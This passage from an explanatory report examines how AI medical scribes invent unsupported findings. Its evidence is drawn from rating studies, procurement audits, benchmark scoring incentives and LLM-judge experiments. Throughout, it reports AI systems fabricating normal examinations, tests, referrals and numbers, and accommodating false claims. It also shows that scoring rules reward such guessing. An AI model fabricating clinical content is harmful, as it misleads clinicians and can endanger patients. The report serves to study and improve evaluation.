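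Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model supported the claim even though its reasoning contained expressions of uncertainty. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a document. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the models tested, classified the answers in the main experiment, but it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 397.

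### How far these results apply to notes

None of these percentages estimates how often a scribe invents an examination. The researchers tested questions and requests with false presuppositions about general facts, not templates. In a request for an overnight note, the presupposition is often true. A nurse may well have looked in every hour, but the model did not receive her entries. The model therefore has to detect that information is missing, which is a different task from detecting a false claim.

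Accommodation is also often the right response to a template. A doctor who uses one with the heading "Physical examination" has usually examined the patient, and a scribe that questioned this at every visit would be a nuisance. The scribe makes a mistake when it has no findings but infers that the examination was normal because it took place.

Two results probably apply to notes. The models accepted plausible presuppositions more readily than odd ones, and they challenged false claims less often when the user wanted a document. In a telephone consultation from Fox and colleagues' audit, the note recorded an examination that the doctor had said was impossible. This single case suggests that a template can outweigh an explicit statement in the transcript.

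### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Developers can train a model to leave a heading blank, but many of the tests they use reward guessing instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that models continue to guess after post-training because most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and a blank scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score even when p is small. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and one may give partial credit.

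As a remedy, they propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A model that is less confident than the threshold does better to leave the answer blank.

For general knowledge, this is a sensible rule. But suppose a note has an empty heading for the lungs, and "lungs clear" is true of 95% of similar patients. The average score for writing it without any evidence would be:

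| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for "lungs clear" | Score for a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −4.00 | 0 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

Even with a penalty of nine points, the model scores better on average by writing "lungs clear". A threshold of 0.99 would prevent this, but the model would still fill in a finding that is normal in 99.5% of patients. That threshold would also suppress a finding the doctor said aloud if background noise left the model only 97% sure of the words. No threshold can solve this, because the scoring depends only on how likely a statement is to be true, and an unsupported normal finding can be more likely to be true than a supported one.

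The grader therefore also has to score whether the model's input supports each finding. Suppose it awards a point only for a true, supported finding and deducts c points for any unsupported one. If the doctor dictated nothing about the lungs, "lungs clear" scores −c whether 95% or 99.9% of patients have clear lungs. A blank scores zero, which is better for any c above zero. A finding that the doctor dictated can still earn a point.

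It is also easier to check whether the model's input supports a statement than whether the statement is true, because the grader needs only the note and the input. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some errors are impossible to judge from the prompt and response alone.

Their argument concerns incentives, and they did not test AI scribes. A company could already penalise unsupported findings when training its own model, but graders of clinical notes can be tolerant of such additions. One set of instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tells the judge that if the doctor said "heart sounds clear", the note may list specific absent sounds, including murmurs. A model trained to satisfy that judge would not be penalised for adding them.

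### Adding report sections to the prompt

Text in a prompt can suggest content, just as an empty heading can. *CCD* tested this by giving LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images, single chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The paper compared the reports the model wrote from a standard instruction alone with those it wrote when the prompt also included a section of the radiologist's original report: the reason for the examination, the technique, the patient's history or the comparison with earlier images.

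The comparison section lowered scores the most. BERTScore, which measures similarity to the radiologist's report, fell from 38.19 to 30.07, and a score for statements about change over time fell from 13.65 to 10.13. The researchers attribute this to the section's references to earlier images, which are not available to the model.

Adding the history slightly raised two scores for similar wording, while all four general scores for clinical content fell slightly. The researchers think the standard phrases in the section made the output sound more like a radiology report. That is plausible, but the changes were tiny, with one wording score rising from 15.60 to 15.64.

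Information in the prompt sometimes helped. Adding the reason for the examination nearly doubled the score for detecting an enlarged heart, from 7.49 to 14.39, but reduced the score for collapsed areas of lung from 43.07 to 37.51. The reason a doctor gives for an X-ray makes some findings more likely, so a model can guess better without using more information from the image. These scores measure agreement with the radiologists' reports, not how many comparisons or findings the model invented.

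### Synthetic notes

The purpose of some projects is to invent findings. Hospitals rarely let developers use real records, so a team at NHS England built software that writes fictional ones. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set of 70 invented patients with about 20 to 50 notes each.

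The software first generates a patient and a reason for admission. GPT-4o then writes a series of events, such as ward rounds and operations, and expands each event into a note. A second step checks that the note includes every detail of the event, but accepts extra "clinically realistic detail" that is consistent with the event, because the notes are meant to be longer than the event descriptions. Finally, the software can add abbreviations and typing errors, with a different error rate for each fictional member of staff.

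Clinicians who reviewed early versions complained that the notes didn't mention staff ruling out red-flag symptoms, the warning signs of a serious condition. The team therefore had a model choose suitable red flags for each patient and added an instruction to record them as ruled out. This makes the notes more realistic, and it is harmless because no real patient's symptoms went unchecked.

The danger arises when people reuse the notes. Poulett and colleagues suggest testing AI discharge summary tools on them. If the notes consistently rule out red flags, a tool that writes "no red-flag symptoms" by default will nearly always match them, so the test won't reveal the fault. A researcher who used the notes to study how often doctors check for red flags would be measuring the team's instructions instead. If a developer trained a scribe on the short event descriptions paired with the finished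 notes, the scribe would learn to add findings that its input lacks.

Poulett and colleagues label the data as synthetic, list fabricated symptoms and test results among its limitations, and state that clinicians have not reviewed the released set. Users would need to keep that information with the notes, because the added typing errors and abbreviations make them look more like real ones.

Developers already train note-writing models on synthetic data. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) used 9,250 pairs of synthetic consultations and notes from another source. Their software flagged serious unsupported claims in nine of 250 reference notes from the same collection, including a medicine that did not appear in the consultation.

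### Fields for "not documented" and "not examined"

A note can also state that information is missing. Fatehi and colleagues at the health services company Optum compared GPT-4.1 with a small model, Gemma 3 4B, that they had trained on the synthetic pairs. They gave both models the same prompt, which asked for a SOAP note with all four sections, told them not to fill gaps, and suggested "Not documented" for a missing chief complaint.

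GPT-4.1 also used the phrase for other gaps, such as vital signs and allergies, and wrote an average of 3.44 such entries per note. The small model wrote none in 250 notes. It also used the heading style of its training notes every time instead of the style in the instructions. Training on finished notes can evidently override an instruction about form, so a vendor that adds "write 'not examined' if there are no findings" to its prompt should check whether the model complies.

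The small model didn't necessarily invent findings where such entries are absent. In the example Fatehi and colleagues print, it left out the vital signs and allergies. Leaving them out is much safer than inventing them, but a reader can't tell whether the doctor skipped the subject or the model dropped it.

The study cannot show whether "Not documented" entries reduce unsupported observations, because the checking software always counted that phrase as supported and no clinician reviewed the results. The software also did not check phrases such as "monitor symptoms". The main accuracy score allowed unsupported pertinent negatives as a normal convention, so an invented "denies chest pain" could leave the score unchanged.

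"Not documented" also doesn't mean the same as "not examined". If a scribe has only the audio and the doctor never mentions the lungs, it can truthfully report that the recording contains no lung findings. Only the doctor knows whether she listened to the lungs. A template could therefore start with "no findings in the recording" and have the doctor change it to "not examined" or enter what she found.

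The software could also ask her. The prompt in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) has a model compare the transcript with the draft and ask one question about an important missing fact, or none if the draft is adequate. The wording of the question matters here too, because "What did you hear in the lungs?" presupposes an examination, while "Did you listen to the lungs?" makes it easier to answer no.

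An examination missing from the notes can also prompt the clinician to do it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system for clinics in Nairobi that reads the clinician's notes and issues green, yellow or red alerts. One example of a red alert in its instructions is a missing abdominal examination in a patient with possible appendicitis. The clinician can then examine the abdomen while the patient is still there. She could also clear the alert by typing "abdomen soft" without examining the patient, so the alert is useful only if she treats it as a reminder to do the examination.

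A hospital doesn't need a language model to write "no data for this period". Record software can find the gaps by checking the times of nursing entries and monitor readings. If there are no data at all, it can block the request for an overnight note before it reaches the model.

A fair test of these designs would use each consultation twice, once with the doctor's spoken findings and once with them deleted. Researchers would count how many findings the model writes when they have been deleted, and how often it writes "no findings in the recording" when they are present. If the test used only the deleted versions, a model that left every examination section blank would get a perfect score.

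## How human raters and buyers score AI notes

Researchers who compare AI scribes with doctors usually ask clinicians to read whole notes and rate them on a form. The most common form is the PDQI-9, or Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which is older than AI scribes. Raters score a note on nine items, each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

### What the PDQI-9 asks

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) evaluated a commercial scribe using eight of the nine items. They dropped the ninth, "up to date", because they considered it irrelevant to such software.

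| Item | Meaning | What a rater needs to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Everything in the note is true. | Knowledge of the visit |
| Thorough | The note covers every issue that matters to the patient. | Knowledge of the visit |
| Useful | The content is relevant and valuable. | The note |
| Organized | The structure helps the reader follow the patient's course. | The note |
| Comprehensible | Nothing is ambiguous or hard to understand. | The note |
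| Succinct | The note is brief and does not repeat itself. | The note |
| Synthesized | The writer understands the patient's condition and can plan care. | The note |
| Internally consistent | No part contradicts or ignores another. | The note |

A rater can therefore score six of the eight items without knowing what happened in the room. A plan that fits invented findings reads as well as one that fits real ones, so the six include usefulness and synthesis, although these arguably depend on the facts too.

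With eight items, totals run from 8 to 40, and a completely false note can lose only four points for accuracy. An invented examination might even raise the total. For example, a scribe might add "neurological examination normal" to a note when nobody tested the patient's reflexes or sensation. A rater might then take off one point for accuracy but add one for thoroughness, because the note seems more complete, and one for organization, because no section is empty.

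Notes can score well as a group even when some contain invented content. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a review, describes an early comparison in which Baker and colleagues found that notes by ChatGPT scored 35.9 on the PDQI-9, compared with 31.6 for dictated notes and 30.4 for typed ones. Four of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained fictitious elements. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date, but the PDQI-9 still works the same way.

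Many researchers now add rating items for hallucination and bias. These help only if the rater has a transcript or recording. Even then, a rating does not identify the faulty sentence, unlike the sentence-by-sentence checks by Asgari and colleagues.

### Eighteen pairs of notes from the Gold Coast

In 2024, a public hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast tried an AI scribe in its outpatient clinics for 16 weeks. Before the trial, the software ran silently in five clinics while the doctors wrote their notes as usual. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports how a senior clinician on the project team rated 18 pairs of notes from these appointments.

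The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.6. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and organization (4.67 against 3.89), but lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

The trial cannot show whether the scribe was less accurate than the doctors, equally accurate or more accurate. Multiplying the average scores by the 18 pairs of notes puts the AI notes 45 points ahead of the doctors' notes overall, including 25 points for thoroughness and organization, but three points behind on accuracy. A single AI note that scored 2 where the doctor's note scored 5 would account for the whole accuracy difference.

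Eighteen notes are also too few to detect uncommon errors. If a scribe invents an examination in one note out of ten, a sample of 18 has a 15% chance of containing no such note.

The rater evidently knew which notes came from the scribe, because only those received scores for hallucination and bias. Those notes averaged 4.83 for freedom from hallucination, but this score did not count towards the total. The rater checked the notes against a transcript that the scribe had produced. If the software transcribed a drug's name incorrectly, the note could contain the same mistake.

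In the staff survey, however, 47% of the 43 clinicians who responded had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those had seen them frequently. The hallucinations included weights and blood pressures that nobody had discussed. This is compatible with the rating of 4.83, since a clinician who used the scribe for weeks needed to see only one such error to report it.

One doctor reading a long passage from the scribe couldn't tell whether the events it described had happened, and said, "I'm just trusting what it wrote down if I can't recall the whole consultation."

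Memon and colleagues report that clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's output without modification. This figure measures how much wording the drafts and final notes had in common across 21 pairs, not how many drafts doctors accepted whole. If a doctor leaves an unsupported "lungs clear" in the note, those words raise the score.

### Ninety-seven visits with Suki's scribe

Palm and colleagues had a larger sample, and their raters did not know whether a person or software had written each note. They used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties from the database of Suki, a company that sells scribe software. The software wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist who had not been at the visit wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians from the specialty then rated both notes, with access to the recording.

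| | Specialist's note | Scribe's note |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Raters found a hallucination | 20% | 31% |
| Raters preferred this note | 39% | 47% |

The 0.05 difference in overall score hardly matters in practice, even though the paper reports it as statistically significant (p = 0.04). The test also treats the 194 paired ratings as independent, although they come from only 97 visits, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

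The difference in hallucinations matters more. Raters found invented content in nearly a third of the scribe's notes but still preferred the scribe's notes more often than the specialists'. A hospital that asked its clinicians only which note they liked better would have missed the invented content. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a guide to testing AI in health care, treats clinicians' satisfaction and note accuracy as separate requirements.

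The 20% rate for specialists is surprisingly high. They may also have added the usual phrases for examinations they could not see, but the paper doesn't list what the raters marked. The form asked whether any *inaccuracies* were due to hallucination, so both rates, like the one from the Davis survey, could leave out unsupported observations that seemed plausible.

One specialist wrote all the human notes in each field, so the results depend heavily on five people. In obstetrics and gynaecology, one rater preferred the specialist's note for 88% of visits and the other for 65%. In cardiology, one rater preferred the scribe's note for 70% of visits and the other for 50%.

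Palm and the other authors all disclose commercial relationships with Suki, which also paid part of the publication fees. The paper states that the funder had no role in the study's design or analysis, but Suki is the first author affiliation listed. The hallucination result is easier to trust than the favourable ones because the company had no reason to want it.

### Eleven scribes in the Veterans Health Administration

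The least favourable results come from a Veterans Health Administration study that Ashok Reddy and colleagues published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five primary care cases in which a real clinician saw actors playing patients, according to Melillo (2026), a report from the American College of Physicians' annual meeting. Three clinicians and AI scribes from eleven vendors then wrote notes on each case from the recording.

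The study had 18 human note takers and 30 raters. The note takers included physicians, nurses and pharmacists, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). NEJM Clinician, a journal digest, reports that six raters scored each note without knowing its origin.

The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. They also scored higher on all ten items of a modified PDQI-9, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination. The AI notes' largest deficits were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organization and 1.03 for usefulness, according to the medical news service HealthDay (2026).

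The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. That recording had loud background noise, and both speakers wore masks. Noise does not explain the whole result, however. The AI notes scored an average of 2.35 points lower per item in this case. If they scored about that much lower on thoroughness, they would still have been nearly a point less thorough in the other four cases.

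Vendor contracts prevented the researchers from reporting results for individual products, as Federal Practitioner notes. A hospital therefore can't find out whether its scribe was among the best or the worst. The VA is nevertheless extending AI scribes to all its facilities in 2026, after a pilot at about ten medical centres (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

### Why the three studies disagree

The studies used different versions of the form, so the table gives average scores per item. For the VA study, it shows only the back pain case.

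| Study | Author of the human note | Recording | Raters | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Coast | The treating doctor, during normal work | Real visits | One, who knew the source | 4.32 | 4.63 |
| Suki | A specialist, from the recording | Real visits, without very poor audio | Two per note, blinded | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| VA, back pain | Clinicians, from the recording | Acted visit with noise and masks | Six per note, blinded | 4.38 | 2.03 |

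The human notes have almost the same average in all three rows, while the AI notes range from 2.03 to 4.63. The raters differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the recordings and products matter a great deal.

The choice of human author probably matters too. A doctor in a busy clinic writes a short note for her own use, so a scribe that records most of the conversation will easily seem more thorough. The VA's note takers only had to write a note. But Suki's specialists also worked from recordings, and raters still found their notes less thorough than the scribe's.

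Scores also differ between products. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a trial in which 18 emergency physicians used two commercial scribes. One scribe averaged 39 points on a modified PDQI-9 and the other 36.5, a gap about as large as the one between the scribe and the doctors in the Gold Coast study. The Suki and Gold Coast studies each tested one product, whereas the VA study averaged scores across 11, possibly including some weak ones.

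Researchers may also make acted cases deliberately hard. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes its scenarios as a stress test. Its AI notes averaged 36.2, lower than the scores other researchers had reported from clinics but similar to those from other simulations.

In a commentary on the VA study, Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group called for research on "real-world performance". They also wanted researchers to include patients' views and policymakers to put care before billing in documentation policies. Their employer already uses AI scribes, but their call for real-world research is reasonable because the study's five recordings cannot represent the range of a clinic's patients, and clinicians weren't allowed to correct the drafts.

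Unsupported findings are harder to identify in notes from real visits, however. When researchers stage a visit, they can decide in advance what the clinician will examine, so they know which findings in the note have no basis. On a real visit, they need an observer or a video to find that out. Using the same rating form in real clinics would make the conversations more realistic, but raters would learn no more about silent examinations.

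### Ontario's procurement test

Some buyers run their own tests. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy a scribe. It sent all bidders the same two simulated conversations, and medical professionals assessed the notes that the vendors returned. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, summarises the assessors' comments on the approved products:

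| Error in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information | 9 |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Key mental health details missing in both tests | 6 |

Every approved vendor made at least one kind of error. The fabricated content included a referral for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. It also included the statement "no masses found", although masses were never discussed in the recordings. The statement can't have come from an examination done without comment, because the patient existed only in the simulation.

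Two conversations can show that a product invents findings, but they can't rule it out. If every scribe invented something in a quarter of its notes, with each note independent of the others, about 44% of vendors would have at least one such note out of two. That is close to the nine in 20 observed, so the 11 vendors with no invented findings may have been lucky.

The errors had little influence on which vendors Supply Ontario approved. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159, or 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Vendors needed 371 points for approval, with no minimum for any criterion, so one with no points for accuracy, security or bias controls could still have reached 407.

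In June 2025, Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025) quoted the chief medical officer of OntarioMD, a partner in the procurement, as saying that primary care physicians had helped develop every criterion, including documentation accuracy. That may be true, but documentation accuracy can hardly change the outcome when it is worth 4% of the score.

The vendors also produced the notes without the assessors watching. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditors point out that a vendor could have processed each recording several times or altered the result. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), an opinion piece by doctors who use scribes, treats this reliance on vendors' own information as more significant than the hallucinations. The two problems are connected, because a vendor that submitted the best of ten attempts would have hidden some of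 its product's hallucinations.

Supply Ontario, not a ministry, responded to the recommendations about AI scribes. It refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together covered them adequately. It agreed to set minimum scores in future and to "consider" live demonstrations. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), the government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations. The auditors will check progress after two and five years.

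The auditors also wanted the software to require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario promised to find out whether this is feasible. A doctor could still confirm a note without remembering whether she had felt for masses.

### What raters can detect with different evidence

Take a note that contains "lungs clear" although nobody mentioned the lungs during the visit. What a rater can find out depends on the evidence available:

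| Evidence | Can the rater tell that the scribe had no source? | Can the rater tell whether anyone listened to the lungs? |
|---|---|---|
| The note alone | No | No |
| The note and an audio recording or transcript | Yes | No |
| The note and the treating doctor's memory | Only if she remembers what she said aloud | Only if she remembers the examination |
| The note, a recording and an observer or video | Yes | Usually |

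The Suki raters had recordings but couldn't see the room, and neither can an LLM judge working from a transcript. The researchers in the emergency departments had both recordings and observers, but they were checking notes written by doctors, not by a scribe.

A test could combine these methods. The VA has already sent actors with hidden recorders to its doctors. After each visit, the actor could complete a short checklist of what the doctor examined, and researchers could run the recording through an AI scribe. They would then know whether the doctor had said each finding in the note aloud, checked for it silently or done neither.

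The number of visits tested matters as much as the method. Ontario used two recordings, but a buyer would need 59 visits in a row without an invented examination to be 95% confident that a scribe invents examinations in fewer than 5% of its notes.

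## One set of notes, a strict judge and a lenient one

Checking 59 visits by hand takes clinicians a long time, so developers often use software to score the notes. Older programs count the words that a model's note shares with a doctor's. Newer ones use an LLM judge, which checks whether the transcript supports each statement in the note. In an April 2026 experiment, a strict judge flagged 35.2% of the content of a set of notes as hallucinated, while a more lenient one flagged 9.1%. The lenient judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress," citing normal vital signs, but the printed transcript contains none.

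### Why word-overlap scores reward stock phrases

The best-known word-overlap scores are BLEU and ROUGE. The simplest form of ROUGE is the number of matching words divided by the number of words in the doctor's note.

Suppose a doctor wrote, "Alert, in no acute distress. Abdomen soft, mild epigastric tenderness." (The epigastric region is the upper middle of the abdomen.) If a model writes "Alert, in no acute distress. Abdomen soft, no epigastric tenderness", it matches nine of the ten words and scores 0.9, even though it reports the only abnormal finding as absent. "Hurts when pressed over the upper stomach" reports that finding correctly but scores zero because it shares no words with the doctor's note.

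Stock phrases raise the score because so many doctors use them. A model that always writes "in no acute distress" gains four matching words whenever the doctor wrote it too, even if the model had no information about how the patient looked. The same effect probably explains the high wording score of the X-ray system that answered "stable" for every pair of images.

The doctors' notes are also a poor standard for scoring. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an audit of 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections. Every note had material discrepancies with its transcript, on average 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A model scored against these notes would do better if it reproduced their errors than if it avoided them.

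In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that these scores measure how similar the wording is, not medical correctness. Researchers still use them. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared 95 language models on clinical tasks and scored the summaries with ROUGE.

### How the two judges worked

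Augnito's *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes the experiment with the strict and lenient judges. Augnito sells clinical documentation software, including an app that writes notes from consultations (The Week, *This AI-powered app notes down doctor-patient talks in real time*, 2023). The company therefore benefits if evaluators count fewer hallucinations, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

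A language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 anonymised consultations in several specialties. The strict judge had to mark a claim as hallucinated if nobody had directly stated it in the conversation. The lenient judge could also accept paraphrases and medically reasonable inferences, and for each claim it received matching entries from a database of medical terms, diagnoses and drug names.

Augnito sorts claims into five tiers:

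| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase or equivalent drug name | "Pain after every meal"; Glucophage | Postprandial pain; metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning pain in the upper abdomen, use of antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculation | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
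| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies alcohol | An alcohol-related condition | Hallucinated |

The example in tier 4 is really a contradiction as well. None of the examples is a normal examination finding that nobody mentioned.

The lenient judge follows five steps for each claim:

1. State the claim.
2. Search the facts from the whole consultation for a direct mention, a synonym or a paraphrase.
3. If there is one, label the claim supported and stop.
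4. If there is none, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a more technical wording. If so, label it supported and stop.
5. Otherwise, label it hallucinated and give the reason.

Augnito kept some strict rules for safety. The judge must reject any specific medicine, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the facts, any diagnosis that nobody stated and the symptoms don't suggest, any procedure or test that nobody mentioned, and anything that contradicts a stated fact. These rules don't mention examination findings, so step 4 can let them through.

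### What the strict judge got wrong

Augnito's criticism of the strict judge is convincing. In the sample consultation, a patient says he has had nausea but no vomiting. The note reads "nausea without emesis", and the strict judge flagged this because "emesis", the medical word for vomiting, does not appear in the transcript. It also flagged "lisinopril", because the patient had called his blood pressure medicine by its brand name, Zestril. Neither change adds information about the patient.

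The diagnosis is a better test of the argument. The doctor never says "peptic ulcer disease", but the patient has pain after meals, has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, often without food, and says his father had ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. Anyone with medical training would conclude that the doctor suspects an ulcer. A note that left out that conclusion would list treatments and tests without the reason for them.

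The strict judge even flagged a useful precaution. The note recommends treating *H. pylori* without penicillin if the test is positive, because the drug once gave the patient a rash. Standard treatment includes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Models trained to satisfy the strict judge would learn to omit such warnings and to repeat patients' words instead of using precise terms.

The human annotators flagged 10.4% of the content, much closer to the lenient judge's 9.1% than to the strict judge's 35.2%. Augnito concludes that most of the strict judge's objections were artefacts of its instructions.

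That is plausible for words like "emesis", but besides accepting synonyms, the lenient judge accepted inferences and standard summaries, searched more widely for support and had a medical database. The paper doesn't report how much each change contributed to the drop of 26.1 percentage points. It would be useful to score the notes with a third judge that accepts synonyms and diagnoses but requires evidence for every examination finding.

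The lenient re-review in the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues was a cleaner test because only the instruction changed. The model confirmed 9.3% of the 1,295 possible errors under the strict standard and 79.0% of the same errors under the lenient one. Strictness has the opposite effect in this test, lowering the error count, because the judge applied it to confirming each possible error rather than to the notes. Unlike Augnito, Fox and colleagues do not claim that either standard gives the true error rate.

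### Vital signs missing from the transcript

Augnito's rule for standard summaries gives "hemodynamically stable" and "in no acute distress" as examples, and allows them "if vitals are normal". This is reasonable for "hemodynamically stable", which summarises blood pressure and circulation. If the doctor reads out a normal blood pressure and pulse, the transcript contains evidence for the phrase.

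The rule works less well for "in no acute distress", which describes how the patient looks. A patient can have severe pain with normal vital signs, and the vital signs don't show whether anyone looked at the patient.

In the sample consultation, the judge did not have even those numbers. According to the paper, "Alert, in no acute distress" is a standard summary for an "ambulatory patient with normal vitals". In the transcript, nobody measures or reports the patient's blood pressure, pulse, temperature, breathing rate or oxygen saturation. The doctor says only that the patient's chart lists high blood pressure. The judge's condition was therefore not met, and the judge accepted the phrase on the basis of normal vitals that were also unsupported.

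The conversation provides some evidence for "alert", because the patient answers a long series of questions sensibly. He can also speak, which makes extreme breathlessness unlikely. But he describes his pain as "pretty bad", and a transcript can't show whether he was bent over or sweating. The phrase is probably true, and the doctor, who was in the room, could confirm it at a glance, but the judge was supposed to decide whether the transcript supported it.

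### The rest of the sample note

Most of the sample note is accurate. Its findings on the abdomen are well supported because the doctor described them aloud: tenderness, no guarding or rigidity, normal bowel sounds and no masses. Besides "in no acute distress", eight details don't match the transcript:

| Note | Transcript |
|---|---|
| "54-year-old" | No age |
| Pain "frequently" wakes him | It "sometimes" wakes him |
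| One glass of wine "nightly" | "Most evenings" |
| "15 pack-year history" | Smoked for about 15 years, amount unknown |
| "Monitor blood pressure" | Nobody mentions it |
| "Reassess in 4-8 weeks" | Return in four weeks, or sooner |
| Consider referral to a gastroenterologist | Nobody mentions it |
| Consider upper endoscopy | Nobody mentions it |

The age may have come from the patient's chart or from a passage removed during anonymisation. The smoking history is harder to explain. *Pack-years* are the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years, so 15 years of smoking equal 15 pack-years only at one pack a day. At half a pack a day, they would equal 7.5. Doctors use this number to help decide who needs lung cancer screening, so a wrong value could affect the patient's care. The model seems to have turned "fifteen years" into the usual unit for smoking, which made the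 statement look more precise than the patient's answer. Wu and colleagues' judge would probably have flagged it, since it was instructed to count invented numbers as hallucinations.

The last two rows show a conflict in the lenient judge's rules. It accepted the referral because guidelines recommend one if treatment fails. Augnito also defends notes that include an order for a blood sugar test nobody mentioned, if the patient has typical signs of diabetes. But the safety rules require the judge to reject such a test. A guideline can show that a test would be sensible, but not that the doctor decided to order it. If the note wrongly says she did, a colleague may wait for the result of a test that was never ordered.

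The paper's evidence on genuine fabrications is also hard to check. Augnito reports that both judges rejected a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither claim appears in the printed sample note, although the paper presents both as part of the same case.

### Inferring a diagnosis and inferring a finding

"Peptic ulcer disease" and "in no acute distress" are both in tier 3, but they serve different purposes in the note. A diagnosis belongs under Assessment, where readers expect the doctor's reasoning, and a colleague who doubts it can check it against the symptoms and findings. Including the ulcer in the sample note was right, but it should have been called "probable" because the doctor was still ordering tests.

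A finding under Objective is supposed to be a fact the doctor reasons from. If a model infers the finding from the likely diagnosis, the reasoning becomes circular. Suppose the doctor in the sample consultation had not examined the patient's abdomen. Many patients with ulcers have tenderness there, so a judge could accept "epigastric tenderness" as a medically reasonable inference. The next doctor would then take the tenderness as evidence of an ulcer.

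Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Before the examination, the doctor thinks an ulcer is as likely as not. Tenderness occurs in 60% of patients with an ulcer and in 30% of similar patients without one. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the finding = odds before × P(tenderness | ulcer) / P(tenderness | no ulcer).

The odds rise from 1 to 2, so the probability of an ulcer rises from 50% to 67%. That is correct if somebody pressed on the abdomen and found it tender. If the model added the tenderness because the symptoms suggested an ulcer, the probability is still 50%, but a reader who trusts the note will put it at 67%.

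An inferred "no guarding or rigidity" would likewise make an emergency seem less likely than the evidence justifies. Inferring the finding from medical knowledge is not the same as examining the patient, however likely the finding is.

A judge can apply this distinction and still accept some conclusions drawn from measurements. For example, "fever" is a fair summary of a recorded temperature of 39 °C. The measurement has to concern the same thing as the summary and be in the model's input.

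### What agreement with clinicians can show

Augnito treats the human annotators' 10.4% as confirmation of the lenient judge's 9.1%. But it compares only the average rates, and two reviewers can flag the same amount of text without flagging the same claims. If both flagged claims at random at these rates, they would still agree on

0.104 × 0.091 + 0.896 × 0.909 = 82%

of them, because each would accept about nine claims in ten. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is

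κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In this example both are 82%, so kappa is zero. Augnito reports neither the claim-by-claim agreement nor a kappa.

Other studies do show agreement between LLM judges and clinicians. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies, of which 13 reported how often the two agreed, with a median of 83%. In the ten that reported kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. Agreement also depends on the reference used. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

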